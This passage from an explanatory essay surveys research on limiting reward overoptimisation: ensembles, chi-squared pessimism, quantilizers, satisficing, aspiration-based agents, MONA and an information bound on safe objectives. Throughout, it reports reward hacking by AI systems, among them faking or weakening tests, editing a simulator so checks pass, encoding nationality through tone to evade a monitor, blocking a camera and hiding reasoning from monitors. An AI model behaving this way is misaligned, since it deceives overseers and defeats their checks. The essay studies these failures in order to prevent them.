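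Suppose all five models score the good answer 0.62, while four score the rare answer 0.45 and the fifth scores it 1.50. The rare answer's average is 0.66, so averaging ranks it first. Its lowest score is 0.45 and its average minus half the variance is 0.57. Both are below the good answer's 0.62, so both cautious rules return the good answer.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and drew up to 12,500 candidates. Under best-of-n, neither cautious rule showed any overoptimisation, but averaging did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Compared with a typical single model, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

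Training was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. A small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality a lot.

Developers can also use disagreement among the ensemble's models as a warning that the proxy is failing, since they can measure it without knowing the outputs' true quality. With noisy labels, training on the average score increased this disagreement by about 2.5 times, compared with about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule.

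But models trained on the same labels can share a mistake, and then their scores don't disagree. In Gans's example, the raters had rewarded a surface feature, so all five models would learn to reward it too. Each would give the rare answer about 0.64, and no way of combining the scores would help. The wrong labels in Coste and colleagues' experiment were random, which is the kind of error an ensemble handles best. The title of Eisenstein and colleagues' 2023 paper states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also need extra memory and computing, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both.

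### A steeper charge for unlikely outputs

Pessimism is also possible with one reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines ε as the square root of the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's outputs. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times more likely, so the average error on the outputs it returns is at most ε√n. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, that bound is 0.2 at n = 16 and 1 at n = 400, where it rules nothing out. The paper also proves that in the worst case the loss grows in proportion to √n, apart from logarithmic factors. Because n is its only setting, best-of-n has to trade off finding good answers, which requires a large n, against avoiding answers the reward model scores wrongly, which requires a small one.

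Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It replaces the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which depends on the square of how many times likelier each output has become. With a penalty weight of b, the solution is

π(y) = π₀(y)·max(0, (r(y) − c)/b),

where c is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. An output's probability now rises in a straight line with its score, and not exponentially. The algorithm draws n candidates and uses their scores to estimate c. It then goes through the candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to (r − c)/b, or zero if that is negative, and returns the first one it accepts. Drawing more candidates makes the approximation more accurate but doesn't increase the pressure, which b controls.

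The difference matters most when the proxy is badly wrong. If the rare answer scores 1.00 and both methods use a penalty weight of 0.1, the rare answer becomes 30 times as common under the KL penalty, and average quality falls to 0.579. Under the χ² penalty, it becomes only 5.4 times as common, and average quality rises to 0.815.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 candidates per question. The table gives the relative change in accuracy compared with a single answer, on primary-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on exam questions in mathematics and chemistry (MMLU):

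| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-n | MMLU, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% | −5.6% | −0.7% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +7.6% | +14.3% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +25.4% | +24.5% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +16.2% | +21.1% |

Many of these differences could be due to chance, and the researchers chose the best b for each setting. Still, pessimism clearly helped on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n did harm. It made little difference on the same problems with the two largest reward models. Replacing OASST with Llama-RM, without any restraint, helped far more than restraining optimisation against OASST. This supports improving the objective first when a better scorer is available.

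### Comparing the situations a system gets into

For an agent, it also matters whether the penalty compares actions or the situations the agent reaches. Suppose an agent deletes a shared folder, using a command that the reference policy would give one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves normally. A KL penalty on actions adds about 6.9 nats for that command and nothing for the hours of work that follow, even though all of that work takes place in a situation the reference policy would rarely have reached.

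*Correlated Proxies*, the paper by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan behind the looser definition of a hackable proxy, therefore penalises changes in how often the system visits each state. *Correlated Proxies* uses the χ² divergence for this and proves a lower bound on the gain in true reward. The reasoning is short. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error uncorrelated with it. A policy whose χ² divergence from the reference policy is D (here without the factor of one half that Huang and colleagues use) can raise the average of that error by at most √D. So

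true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·D)] / ρ.

In Gans's original example, ρ is 0.88. If a model never gives the mediocre answer and gives the rare one 4% of the time, its proxy gain and √D are both about 0.98. The bound then guarantees a gain of 0.58 standard deviations, or 0.09 points of true quality, compared with an actual gain of 0.14 points. If a model always gives the rare answer, its proxy gain is 1.25, but √D is 7 and the deduction is 3.3, so the bound correctly no longer guarantees a gain.

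*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives the penalty's weight as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the proxy's correlation with the true reward, so a more accurate proxy needs a smaller penalty. A team can estimate ρ from ordinary behaviour before any optimisation, which makes it more practical than an angle between rewards. But an estimate from a small sample can be badly wrong. A sample of 50 of Gans's outputs has a 36% chance of missing the rare answer. If it does, the correlation would appear to be exactly 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero.

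Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a network to tell the two policies' states apart. They tested traffic control, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and a language model trained on human feedback. Penalising changes in visited states gave better true reward than penalising changes in actions. In some environments, the action penalty was hard to tune so that it prevented reward hacking but still allowed any improvement. The χ² penalty was also less sensitive to its weight than the KL penalty. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing states adds little, because the answer doesn't affect the model's later inputs. The approach should help more with agents that work for hours, though none of the four tests involved one.

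### Errors with heavy tails

A limit on KL divergence is useful only if a small divergence means little damage. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when proxy scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x² under the reference policy, so one output in a million scores above 1,000. A model that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 or more with a divergence of 0.08 nats. If it instead produces outputs that score above 10,000, which are one in 100 million under the reference policy, 0.1% of the time, the average again rises by about 10 or more, but the divergence is only 0.01 nats. Producing even higher scores, more rarely, can make the divergence as small as one likes for the same gain.

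If the high scores are errors, true quality barely changes, because the model behaves normally almost all the time. The standard formula also fails for every positive β, because Z is infinite for any heavy-tailed score. The theorem also covers penalties on the KL divergence between visited states.

Kwa and colleagues' result shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They think ordinary training with a fixed penalty weight would more likely increase both the score and the divergence. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, where making rare hacks more extreme may be the easiest way to raise the score.

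The objection is weak for the reward models they examined. The best text their search found for one model scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. That text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by only about 0.02. Those models are from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger search might do better. Scores from a verifier that outputs only 0 or 1 can't be heavy-tailed, and developers can cap any other score.

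A cap has drawbacks where the goal itself is heavy-tailed. Capped rewards would give a trading agent no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. Product metrics are more likely to cause trouble than reward models. Facebook's uncapped post scores, for example, look much more like Kwa and colleagues' bad case.

A KL penalty can still fail when the reward model's errors have thin tails. Gao and colleagues saw quality decline with learned reward models, and Kwa and colleagues' best explanation is that large errors tend to occur in low-quality outputs. Language models today are more exposed to this problem than to heavy-tailed errors.

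### A reference policy that only imitates people

The second objection concerns the reference policy, which in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) has learned to predict what trustworthy people do. Such a predictor can't rule out everything those people would never do. If it gives an action a probability of one in a thousand because its data doesn't show whether they would take it, a policy that always takes the action has a divergence of only 6.9 nats from the predictor, but an infinite divergence from the people if they would never take it.

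The theorem implies that this problem is worse for capable systems. In an unprecedented situation, a careful predictor should assign some probability to many behaviours, especially simple ones such as "from now on, do whatever maximises the reward". The penalty for switching to that behaviour therefore depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the new event, not on how long the behaviour lasts. More training data hardly helps, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

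Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The model played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited its KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Once the silence was established, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the KL divergence. An AI judge preferred the original model's conversations 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the teacher was silent at least as often.

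So a limit per word can give false comfort, and developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation or task. The budgets in this experiment weren't loose either. Some of Coste and colleagues' training runs passed 150 nats, though the researchers estimated the divergence differently.

The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem, which assumes an ideal predictor that no real model matches. Silence was a simple habit, not a plan to seize control of the reward, a failure that Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to show. Giving empty replies zero reward would also have removed this exploit.

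The more ordinary version of the problem applies to present-day agents. Suppose a coding agent's reference policy fakes a test result in one attempt in a thousand, and passing the test earns 1 point. If the penalty for departing from the reference policy has a weight of 0.01, faking the result every time incurs a penalty of only 0.07 points. That won't deter an agent that can't solve the task honestly. Staying close to a reference policy protects only against behaviour that the policy makes extremely unlikely, so it doesn't protect against the most common cheats.

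Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible model of human behaviour. If one of those models gives an action zero probability, so does the imitator, and no finite KL budget allows that action. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as the correct model is among the plausible ones, a system that stays within a given KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the people it imitates. In theory, requests for help become rare over time, but Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute the imitator for a large model. An ensemble might approximate it, though they were reluctant to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

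## Can an agent be designed not to maximise?

A KL penalty limits how far an optimiser can go, but within that limit it still searches for the highest score. Other proposals change the agent's decision rule. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called their aim mild optimisation. *Mild optimization*, an article on the AI risk forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI that has to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser would stop once it had painted the car.

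Giving an AI a modest goal isn't enough to stop it from maximising. Suppose it scores 1 point if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing to its score, but a maximiser still prefers a plan that works with 99.99% probability to one that works with 99.9%, and may use more and more resources to raise that probability. A penalty for side effects has a similar problem, because a maximiser will push the measured side effects towards zero and may find flaws in the measure as it does so. The article therefore recommends combining a small goal and a side-effect penalty with a search that doesn't optimise hard for either. It adds that a mild optimiser must not build a strong one to do the job.

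### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. It starts from a base distribution, which is a trusted range of actions with a probability for each. These could be the actions a person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely each one is. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. The quantilizer imitates the base distribution when q = 1, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over only the actions that the base distribution includes.

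This rule limits the harm from anything the score leaves out. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The kept probabilities add up to q, so making them add up to 1 means dividing each by q. Actions below the cut-off get zero, and an action that straddles it gets only part of its share, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning harm that the score doesn't count. If c(a) is never negative, then

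Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]·c(a) = (1/q)·Σ D(a)·c(a).

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, illustrates hidden cost with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. If one in a billion of the plans that human traders would follow causes a crash, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one in 10 million chance of following such a plan each time it makes a decision.

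The developer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, only that they are rare or mild under the base distribution. A maximiser offers no comparable guarantee. If it always takes an action that people would take once in a million times, the harm not captured by its score could be a million times the human average. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and Taylor also proved that no other rule with this limit achieves a higher expected score. It achieves this by raising the probability of the top-scoring action as far as the limit allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

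A KL penalty limits the average change in probability, not the largest change. In one of the earlier examples of heavy-tailed errors, the reference policy produced certain outputs once in 100 million times and the model produced them 0.1% of the time, yet the divergence was only 0.01 nats. A 0.01-quantilizer would produce those outputs at most once in a million times.

In Gans's example of three answers, the rare answer has the highest proxy score and the lowest quality, so it is always the first that a quantilizer keeps:

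| q | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Rare answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

At q = 0.5 the quantilizer does better than best-of-n or a KL penalty at their best settings (0.84 and 0.86 respectively). It removes all the mediocre answers and only doubles the frequency of the rare one. Best-of-2 also at most doubles any output's probability, but its average quality is only 0.81 because both draws are sometimes mediocre. Quantilizers and best-of-n, unlike a KL penalty, depend only on the order of the scores, so the size of the proxy's error doesn't affect them.

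At q = 0.02, however, the quantilizer is as bad as a maximiser. Its guarantee still holds, but it only limits the probability of the rare answer to 50 times 2%, or 100%, so the quantilizer can give that answer every time.

### How small should the fraction be?

A smaller q raises the expected score but loosens the limit on hidden cost. Suppose scores under the base distribution follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the average hidden cost is 0.05 on the same scale. Subtracting the largest possible hidden cost from the average score gives the result that the quantilizer can guarantee:

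| q | Average score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

The best choice is close to q = 0.1. If the average hidden cost were above about 0.40, no value of q would guarantee a positive result. In the 2016 post *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor treats the score as an estimate of the true objective that is accurate on average across the base distribution, and assumes the worst about where its errors lie. The best response is then to use a quantilizer if one can guarantee a positive result, and otherwise to do nothing.

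Nobody knows the hidden cost, so Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes deriving the strength of optimisation from something a developer can measure, the proxy's average error on examples outside its training data. The smaller this error, the harder the agent may optimise. With this measure, the best rule is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the best rule also excludes the very highest-scoring options because their scores are too uncertain. In Gans's example, this could exclude the rare answer, which a quantilizer always keeps. Gillen expects the method to limit what agents can do until developers have much better proxies, since strong optimisation requires very high confidence in the score. An average over test examples can also miss rare and very costly actions, which quantilizers are meant to guard against.

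### A base distribution that people can trust

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers using a language model as a quantilizer's base distribution. The developer could prompt it to describe how a good person would do the task, draw about 1/q answers and return the best. However, the model might write as someone who believes they are good but isn't. Asking for an extremely capable person gives better plans but also more dangerous ones. With many draws, the model might even write one of the answers as a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist.

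The limit of 1/q also applies to good results. If one human attempt in a million would solve a hard research problem, a 0.01-quantilizer solves it at most once in 10,000 attempts. A quantilizer is therefore a poor choice for tasks that need something people almost never do. Selection by repeated sampling also takes a lot of computing power, because each halving of q doubles the number of draws. Jermyn suspects that the same computing power would achieve more if developers used it for a larger model. A reader suggested training another model on the selected answers, which would avoid repeated sampling after release.

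For ordinary cheating, the base distribution often isn't safe enough. If a coding agent's base distribution includes faking a test result once in a thousand attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer will fake one at most 1% of the time, but a 0.001-quantilizer might do so every time.

### Many decisions in a row

An agent that works for hours makes many choices, and small increases in probability multiply. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps and people would take each step 1% of the time, so they would complete the plan one time in a million. If each step scores in the top 10%, an agent that quantilizes every choice separately at q = 0.1 takes each step 10% of the time and completes the plan one time in a thousand. The plan becomes a thousand times more likely, even though each step becomes only ten times more likely.

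This is a problem when actions that are harmless alone do harm together, but not when each decision does separate damage, because the total is then still at most 1/q times the base total. The agent can avoid the problem by quantilizing over whole plans, which Gillen suggests doing step by step, with each choice depending on those already made. But the 1/q limit then applies to the whole task, so the agent must select less strongly at each decision. With q = 0.1 and ten decisions, it can select on average only about as strongly as if it kept the top 79% each time. With a hundred decisions, this rises to the top 98%, which is hardly any selection.

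### When imitation or maximisation does better

The 1/q limit depends on the assumption that unmeasured effects are only ever harmful. Suppose half the actions in the base distribution do 10 points of unmeasured good and the other half do 10 points of unmeasured harm, so the average is zero. If the score ranks the harmful half higher, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only from harmful actions and does 10 points of harm.

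*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out which rule gives the best guarantee under different assumptions. A quantilizer is best when unmeasured benefits are limited but unmeasured harms aren't. If only the harms are limited, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the score, which can lose no more than that limit, or imitating the demonstrations, which loses no more than their average unmeasured harm. If neither is limited, only imitation gives any guarantee. Long-lasting decisions that affect many people may be closest to this last case, since people can't say in advance how good or bad the unmeasured effects could be.

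Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In one, a car started between two hills and the true goal was to reach the finish line quickly, but the score rewarded moving to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to travel far without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, players could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the true goal penalised doing so. The quantilizers were small neural networks that learned to copy only the top-scoring fraction of the demonstrations.

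The maximisers exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on the true goal. The quantilizers did not consistently beat plain imitation, however. On the hopping robot, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in pinball, the only task where the theory provided a guarantee. A small q leaves few demonstrations to learn from (the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four), so lack of data may explain part of the result.

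### Accepting what is good enough

The idea of stopping at a good enough result is much older than quantilizers. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people can't compare every option, so they search until they find one that meets their aspiration level. He called this satisficing. Reinhard Selten later developed a theory of how people raise or lower their aspirations over time.

Programmers build the same habit into software. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes Rosenfeld and Kraus's 2009 study of 98 programs that computer science students wrote for two kinds of optimisation problem. For one kind, a search for goods, some students were told to maximise and others to reproduce their own behaviour, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The programs generally dealt with certain variables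 first, stopped searching on a variable once its value was good enough, and often changed that threshold as they went.

A coding agent that keeps trying until the tests pass is also a satisficer, since it accepts any program that passes. Satisficing offers little protection when the threshold is out of reach, as the behaviour of agents on impossible tasks shows. Selten's theory suggests lowering the aspiration when the search fails. For a coding agent, that could mean accepting a partial fix and reporting what is missing.

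Even when the agent can reach the threshold, satisficing doesn't determine which acceptable option it takes. In Gans's example, suppose a satisficer accepts any answer with a proxy score of at least 0.6. If it draws answers from the model and returns the first acceptable one, it gives the good answer 96% of the time and average quality is 0.88, as with a quantilizer at q = 0.5. If it instead lists the acceptable answers and returns the highest-scoring one, it always gives the rare answer and quality is 0.40.

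The same objection about extreme plans appears on LessWrong. An AI that needs a 95% chance of painting a car pink may choose a plan that reaches 99.999999% by consuming enormous resources, because that plan also meets the threshold. It may also build a maximiser or turn itself into one, which can be an easy way to get an acceptable result. A satisficer's rule permits this without favouring it.

According to MIRI, a quantilizer is less exposed to this risk because it would rarely delegate to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under its base distribution. This helps less if the base distribution is drawn from the behaviour of today's programmers, who routinely delegate work to powerful coding agents. Gillen concedes that a quantilizer might build a maximiser and suggests an extra penalty on plans that gain much more power than expected.

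*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives another reason not to rely only on changing the decision rule. It proves that any rule that depends only on the expected utility of the options will, for most utility functions, tend to choose options that keep more possibilities open. In Pac-Man, for example, such agents tend to stay alive, even if they minimise their average reward. A quantilizer whose base distribution gives all options equal probability is also a rule of this kind. A quantilizer's protection therefore has to come from a base distribution in which dangerous options are rare, not from randomising alone.

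### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and several collaborators design agents that aim for a range of results rather than a threshold, which has no upper limit. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), the user chooses several quantities to track and states which combinations of expected totals are acceptable. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score, and more of any of them isn't automatically better.

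The agent turns a target for the whole task into targets for each step. It first works out which expected totals it can still reach from its current situation. It then chooses probabilities for its possible actions and gives each action a target, so that the average of these targets, weighted by those probabilities, lies within the current target. After it acts and sees the result, it sets a target for the remaining steps that accounts for what it has already gained or spent.

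Suppose an agent should collect a total of 10 units on average over two steps, and can collect anything from 0 to 8 in the second step. Its first action brings in either 8 units or none, with equal probability. It can aim for 4 more units after the good outcome and 8 after the bad one, which makes the total 12 or 8 and the average 10.

Dima and colleagues prove that an agent which follows this procedure always meets a feasible target in expectation. The computation needed to prepare for a task grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, so the method takes about as much computation as ordinary planning. But the proof requires a complete model of the environment, with a finite number of situations and no way to return to an earlier one. A planner can have such a model of a simulated warehouse, but is very unlikely to have one of the internet.

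A target for expected totals also doesn't rule out extreme actions. If the AI with the pink car has to succeed with a probability between 95% and 97%, it could carry out the enormous plan 96% of the time and do nothing otherwise. An average of 10 units could also come from a 1% chance of 1,000 units. Dima and colleagues therefore treat the target as only part of the design. Because many policies meet it, the agent can use further safety criteria to choose the more cautious ones. These criteria are rules of thumb, and the proof doesn't show that they prevent harm.

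The user also has to set the right target. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content feed, total utility peaked when revenue and engagement added up to 10, but a maximiser pushed the sum to 14.1. An agent that aimed for 10 would have no reason to go further, but somebody would have to know to choose 10. Selten's theory also leaves open where people's initial aspirations come from, though it describes how they adjust them. If the target doesn't mention diversity or well-being, nothing stops the agent from letting them fall to zero while it meets the target.

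### Rewarding one step at a time

A design from Google DeepMind keeps the maximiser but makes it short-sighted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim at reward hacking that takes several steps, such as weakening a test early on and benefiting from it later. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

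reward now + expected rewards from all later steps,

often with a discount for later ones. MONA replaces this with

reward now + the overseer's approval of the action.

The approval is a person's or an AI judge's prediction of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing how things turn out. The agent can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that this overseer recognises as useful. Training doesn't reward the agent for an early step just because that step led to a high score later.

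Suppose a model writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being correct, but the code earns 1 point with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests because they lead to a total of 2 points rather than 1.6. MONA counts only the 1 point for the tests when training the test-writing step, so the model gains nothing from making them easy, even if the overseer never notices that easy tests are a problem.

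Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, on a task of this kind. An AI judge rewarded the model's tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, and its code did badly on thorough held-out tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests. Both models tried the hack during training, but the one trained with MONA had no incentive to keep using it. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and this may have affected what it learned.

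In the second task, the same kind of model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It summarised a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but expressed doubts about how little money an otherwise identical English applicant had left. The monitor caught almost none of this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect its results.

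In a third, simpler test, the researchers varied how far ahead the agent looked. An agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push both in and score twice. Agents learned to do this only when they looked more than one step ahead. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task at all. Even with large errors, there was some intermediate distance at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

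The approval has to be based on a prediction. In the loan task, the researchers also tried approving each rewritten application according to the decision a separate, fixed model made from it. The hack came back, because the trained model learned to influence the fixed model through the tone of its rewrites.

MONA reduces performance wherever the best plan is one that people wouldn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues' example is a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, that would weaken the program with no benefit in return. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. A chatbot can still flatter its user in one reply, and in the programming task the model could still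 write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, which for a coding agent could mean assessing thousands of commands and giving up the easily obtained signal from the final test results.

### How much of this has left the laboratory

MONA is the only one of these designs that the papers test on a language model, and its two language tasks had just two steps each. Carey's quantilizers were small networks that played games, and LessWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Of the methods tested on language models, the one most like a quantilizer is soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues studied. It also chooses at random in a way that favours good candidates. Like ordinary best-of-n, it can't raise any output's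 probability by more than a factor of n, so Taylor's limit holds with n in place of 1/q.

None of the papers reports a product that uses its design. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems because they think better monitoring can still catch most reward hacking with fewer drawbacks. But they warn developers not to use a monitor's output as a reward in ordinary training over a whole task, unless they can accept a model that learns to hide its reasoning from the monitor.

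## Do very capable systems need a limit however carefully the objective is written?

Some researchers argue that very capable systems need a limit on optimisation, however good the objective looks. A team that finds a fault in its objective can usually correct it, as Facebook did with the "angry" reaction and Lean's developers did with their kernel. But these researchers think that a very capable system's objective would have too many possible faults to correct in advance, and that a single missed one could do irreversible damage.

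### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise this concern as a theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. The theorem covers objectives that depend only on outcomes, which they call consequentialist. A designer can use such an objective to reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The alternative is to judge the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate what people do.

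The theorem relies on two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, a way of acting that reflects no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. A humanoid robot with a random, untrained network would fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second is a highly capable agent that maximises an uninformed reward, such as the scores a random network gives to camera images. It would rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images, and the result might look nothing like the world people know. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if its average value falls below a threshold between these two baselines. An agent must be competent to cause a catastrophe in this sense, since one that knows nothing can't do much harm.

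One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective depends on the number of outages and the results of periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who thought of these two tricks could rule them out, but there are too many others to list.

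The theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ D(V ‖ U) / a.

Here V is the safety threshold, and U is the average true value that results from maximising an uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability, a, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and U:

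D(V ‖ U) = V·log₂(V/U) + (1 − V)·log₂[(1 − V)/(1 − U)].

The paper explains the result with a simple case, in which the standard deviation drops out. Suppose that in an endless list of outcomes, one in a thousand is safe and worth 1, and the others are worth 0. An uninformed policy produces a safe outcome 95% of the time, and the designer wants the agent to do so at least 90% of the time. Each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, which is the same as sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups when only one group is attainable.

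The designer has to write the objective before anyone knows which group that is, so the objective must identify a safe outcome in about 90% of the groups. Picking out one outcome in a thousand takes about 10 bits. The formula gives an average of 8.5 bits per group, or 8.5 million bits in total. Other numbers give:

| Chance that an outcome is attainable | Share of outcomes that are safe | Minimum information |
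|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8,500 bits (about 1 kilobyte) |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 8.5 million bits (about 1 megabyte) |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 17.5 million bits (about 2 megabytes) |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 8.5 trillion bits (about 1 terabyte) |

The number of bits required only doubles if safe outcomes become a thousand times rarer, but it grows a thousandfold when outcomes are a thousand times less attainable. A person provides at most one bit by comparing two outcomes, so providing 8.5 million bits would take at least 8.5 million comparisons, 28 times as many as in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used.

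For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. This is probably an overestimate, because the theorem requires only enough bits to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If only a thousandth of the details affect safety, each outcome would take gigabytes instead of terabytes. Covering millions of outcomes would still take millions of gigabytes, far more than anyone could supply.

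### What the theorem assumes

The theorem treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so someone who learns that one blackout is bad can infer nothing about any other blackout. Because real preferences are not like this, Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes form clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same value, but the values of different clusters are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance of reaching a cluster.

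They argue that clustering helps little, because similar outcomes are likely to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they use, the agent can reach either every outcome in a cluster or none of them. But some clusters may be broad enough for the agent to reach part of them in nearly every environment. For example, "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt" describes a vast number of outcomes. If the agent could reach the most attainable cluster half the time, the minimum in the simple case would be only 17 bits.

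How much the theorem matters therefore depends on whether safe outcomes form a few broad clusters that people can describe. Everyday experience suggests they do, since a short instruction is usually enough when we ask another person to do something. But extremal failures suggest some caution, because a description that works for ordinary outcomes can also include terrible ones that nobody imagined.

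Independence also implies that people's preferences contain unlimited information, since every outcome on an endless list adds more. But a person's actual preferences fit in one brain, so a finite description of them must exist. An objective that contained all of that description would be safe at any level of capability, but nobody knows how long the description would be or how to extract it.

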